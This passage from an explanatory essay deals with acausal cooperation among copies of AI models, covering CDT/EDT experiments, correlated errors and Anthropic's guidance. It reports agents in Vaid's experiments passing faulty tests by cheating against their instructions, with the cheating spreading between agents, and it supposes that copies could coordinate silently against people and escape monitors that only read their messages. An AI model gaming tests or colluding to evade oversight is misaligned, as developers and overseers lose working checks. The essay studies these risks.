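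The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate CDT. In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. If all the copies cooperate with probability *p* in those prompts, each earns an average of 9*p* − 8*p*², which is highest when *p* is about 56%. Copies that chose the best shared policy would therefore defect almost half the time, and the training would reward those defections. Kimi may have partly learned from these games that defecting is part of a good joint plan, although that wouldn't explain why it came to prefer CDT in the abstract.

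The research note suggests a defence that resembles universalization. Developers could train or instruct a model to choose and follow the policy it would selfishly want all its copies to follow. The model would then be asking Roemer's Kantian question. In the market game, the answer is to always cooperate, so there are no defections for training to reward. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time, and the defections would return. The model would also need a reliable way to randomise, such as a tool that supplies random numbers.

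The researchers describe their set-up as very simplified and chosen to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. Ordinary training with several agents may push models towards CDT much more weakly, though there may also be far more of it.

### How could researchers isolate the human contribution?

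All of these models were trained on text that included human arguments about decision theory, so the results can't show what a model would do without those arguments. The direct way to find out is to train several models from scratch on different text.

Researchers would train one model on ordinary text and a second on the same text without any discussion of Newcomb's problem, superrationality, twin prisoner's dilemmas and similar topics. A third model's text would include the decision theory but leave out as much as possible of the everyday material about voting, sharing and asking "What if everyone did that?" Researchers would test all three in unfamiliar games with different payoffs and similarity scores, both before and after people rate the models' answers.

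| If cooperation comes mainly from | Without the decision theory | Without the everyday material | After the rating stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Little change | Less cooperation at every similarity score | Little change |
| Written arguments | Much weaker response to similarity | Little change | Little change |
| Raters' preferences | Little or no cooperation until the rating stage | Little or no cooperation until the rating stage | More cooperation |
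| Working it out | Response to similarity remains | Response to similarity remains | Little change |

The test should measure choices rather than opinions, because asking a model whether it agrees with CDT won't work if its training data didn't cover CDT. It should also include scores based on coin tosses, which shouldn't affect the choices of a model that relies on evidence.

This would be hard to do well. Stories about twins and clones contain some of the same arguments, and removing every trace of human cooperation from the training data would make the data useless. Training many large models would be expensive, while small ones might fail the test because they can't reason well enough. Researchers would need to check that the second model could still solve ordinary problems about probability and games. If it could, but did not factor in the similarity between decision-makers, the best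 explanation for the other models' behavior would be that they learned it from written arguments.

A cheaper experiment would add human data instead of removing it. Researchers could train one copy of an existing model on records of real prisoner's dilemma experiments, including what each player knew about the other's move. They could train a second copy on the same records with the players' knowledge shuffled, which would keep the overall rate of cooperation the same but remove its connection with uncertainty about the other's move. If the first copy then responded more strongly than the second to similarity in new games, it would have learned something from how people choose, beyond how often they cooperate.

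## What follows when the agents are copies of one AI system?

A voter who wants to take her cohort into account doesn't know who belongs to it or how closely their decisions follow hers. A company that runs 10,000 instances of one AI model, each a separate running copy with its own task and conversation, knows exactly how many there are. It can also measure how often they agree by giving many of them the same problem, while an election can't be rerun to measure this for voters.

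Game theory normally assumes that separate players decide independently. Kundu and colleagues report that Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2023 that AI agents may use the same module to make their decisions, in which case nobody can assume independence. Two companies that negotiate through AI agents could easily be in this position, because both will want one of the few best models.

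The argument about copies weakens a common objection to the similarity argument, that real decision-makers are never alike enough for it to matter. But it doesn't show that copies should cooperate. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept that two copies will choose alike and still defect, as GPT 5.4 mini did when told the other agent was 100% similar.

### How closely do copies' choices match?

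Randomness can still make copies disagree. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that a model may respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, and they argue that evaluations should control for this randomness.

Suppose a copy in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't know its own tendencies. It thinks the model either cooperates 95% of the time or defects 95% of the time, and that both are equally likely. If it finds itself cooperating, the cooperative tendency becomes 95% likely, so the chance that another copy cooperates is

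0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

If one copy finds itself cooperating, the chance that the other cooperates is 90.5%. If it finds itself defecting, the chance is 9.5%. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating if the difference between these chances is above 50 percentage points. Here it is 81, so EDT recommends cooperating.

Suppose the developer tells the copy that in thousands of tests the model cooperated 95% of the time. The copy's own choice then shows only how its random draws came out. Another copy will cooperate with 95% probability either way, so under EDT the first copy should defect. Precise measurements of the copies can therefore screen off the evidence that one copy's choice gives about another's, just as a good poll can for voters. But the tested copies hadn't read the test results. If every copy reads them, they all face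 a new prompt, and the old rate may no longer apply.

Copies can also differ because of their context. According to Kundu and colleagues, exact copies must have the same underlying model, quantization (how coarsely the developer rounds the model's numbers to save memory), surrounding software and instructions.

Small differences can matter more in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a similarity equilibrium among *n* agents, each player's payoff falls short of the best shared plan by at most

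R × (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

Here *b* is the chance that another agent makes the same change of strategy, and R is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1% of R for two agents and about 9% for ten. For a hundred agents, the chance that all 99 others follow is only 37%, so the limit rises to 63%. The shortfall may be much smaller if a project can succeed without everyone's cooperation.

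### Cooperation when agents see how much they differ

Agents can cooperate in a one-shot game without being exact copies or reading each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two people each choose a program to play for them. Before moving, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are.

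The main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each program receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than the program's cut-off. The number is the gap between the two programs' cut-offs plus random noise between 0 and 1, which differs for each program.

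If both owners choose a cut-off of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers hers to 0.9 in order to defect occasionally. The gap is now 0.1, with two effects:

- Her program defects when its noise is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. Each defection gains her 1 point, or 0.2 points on average.
- The other program defects when its noise is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. Each defection costs her 3 points, or 0.3 points on average.

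She loses more than she gains, and the same is true of any other change to her cut-off. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

A follower of CDT can accept this result, because the owner's choice of cut-off affects the number the other program receives. This is therefore not strictly acausal coordination. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the similarity score was fixed before the models chose, so nothing they did could change it.

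Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, two programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could get if the other tried to minimize her payoff. These outcomes include some very lopsided ones, such as one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time. The measure can be as crude as "same" or "different."

Fairer outcomes depend on a more natural measure of similarity between programs. The researchers consider symmetric games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. In these games, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats both players alike, counts copies as the most similar programs and meets one more technical condition.

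Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and programs can easily end up there. In experiments, programs that started out random and took turns learning their best response to each other generally learned to defect. They reached partial cooperation only if they had first been trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random programs.

### Why might people want copies to reason this way?

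Copies that take their similarity into account could pay for things that none of them would pay for alone. Suppose 100 companies rely on the same free software, and each has an agent running on the same model. Each agent can give $1 towards maintaining the software, and every dollar produces $2 of benefits, shared equally among the companies.

An agent that gives alone gets its company only 2 cents back. But if each of the other 99 does the same with probability *b*, its company gets an average of

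$2 × (1 + 99*b*) / 100

This is more than $1 if *b* is above 49/99, or about 0.495, so agents that follow EDT would pay for the maintenance even if they were only moderately alike. If the agents followed CDT and each cared only about its own company's money, none would pay, however alike they were.

The same applies to moral public goods, which many people value for moral reasons but not enough to pay for alone. The mildly altruistic person who considered cutting her carbon emissions needed nine others to cut theirs too, and she couldn't easily tell whether they would. An agent that manages her donations might know that thousands of copies are making the same decision for similar people. It would still need her permission to donate, since the money is hers.

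A developer can get some of these benefits without asking copies to infer one another's choices. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices," because many people with different intentions send similar messages. Claude can imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to them all. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can answer. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some other requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm people.

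This exercise resembles universalization, but it often gives the same answer as considering a single conversation. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 users would each gain $10 from an answer, and the remaining user would do $5,000 of harm. Answering them all does $4,990 of good. In a single conversation, the chance of the harm is 1 in 1,000, so answering does an average of $4.99 of good, which is the same total divided by 1,000.

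The two methods can disagree when the effects don't simply add up. One adviser who nudges clients towards her political views has little effect on public debate, but a model that nudges millions of people could make their opinions more uniform. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. As with the cohort of 200,000 voters, the average effect per conversation can be larger than the effect of one conversation on its own.

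A copy that adopts such a policy because its developer trained it to is following a shared rule, not coordinating acausally.

### What could go wrong?

Copies can all make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each have a 1% chance of getting a question wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 of them will get it wrong. Now suppose the advisers are 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy get it wrong. The average number of errors is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000.

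*Claude's Constitution* gives the risk of duplicated errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. If Claude wrongly decides that an employer is committing fraud, for example, it may make the same mistake in many other conversations.

Shared flaws also make copies poor checks on each other. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of bug 10% of the time. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes independent errors, both will miss such a bug only 1% of the time, but if the second reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same bugs, the rate stays at 10%.

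Using a different company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that on one dataset two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models would agree a third of the time. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

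A shared flaw is a common cause, so none of these problems requires acausal reasoning. But copies might also use acausal reasoning to act together against other people's interests. The reasoning that leads agents to maintain shared software could also lead sellers' agents to keep prices high, as in the pricing game. If copies had aims that their developer didn't share, each might ignore another's misconduct because it expected the others to do the same. They would not need to exchange messages, so a monitor that only read their communications could miss the coordination.

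Anthropic's guidance partly addresses coordination between copies. Anthropic asks Claude not to collude with other AI systems, "or other copies of Claude," in unsafe behaviour such as evading human oversight. It also asks each instance not to do these things on its own, so the guidance applies whether or not the copies have communicated.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. They note that people who tried this in the past needed the cooperation of "many hands," such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Copies may be a less dependable check than people. If 1,000 soldiers decide independently and each has a 30% chance of refusing, about 300 will refuse. If 1,000 copies all make the same decision, with a 30% chance of refusing, there is a 70% chance that none will refuse. But if the developer has made refusal reliable, all 1,000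 will refuse.

Training that favours CDT, as in the experiment on Kimi, might make silent cooperation among copies less likely. But it would remove the benefits of that cooperation as well as the dangers, and the copies would still make the same mistakes.

### Are the copies just watching one another?

When many copies misbehave at once, it may be because they saw each other do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which only code that cheated could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

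Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected." The record was empty in the first round. The table combines results from three of the experiments.

| What the agent had | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team | 7% |
| A team and an empty record | 33% |
| A team and an empty record, without the sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 6% |
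| No team, but with that sentence | 44% |
| A team and a record of only honest work | 4% |
| A team and a record with an accepted cheat | 94% |

In the first round, agents cheated without having seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this cheating, which might look like acausal coordination, to a common cause, the one sentence about acceptance. Agents without a team also cheated when they read that sentence, and agents in a team rarely cheated when Vaid removed it.

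The jump to 94% came from contact between the agents. When other agents saw an accepted cheat, they learned how to pass the test and had reason to think the system would allow it. Cheating also spread when most cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

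Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated reached 30% after a few rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Similarity can't explain this difference, because all the agents ran on the same model and so were as similar to distant agents as to their neighbours. Good behaviour also spread through contact. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated.

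Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents act alike because they communicated or because they are similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents whose bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been inclined to misbehave before they read it.

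A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different remedy. Hiding teammates' work would stop agents from copying it, and rewriting the instructions would remove a common cause, such as the sentence about acceptance. Neither would stop agents that infer one another's choices from their own. To detect such agents, researchers would have to prevent all contact, keep the instructions otherwise the same, and vary only what each agent knows about how the others decide.
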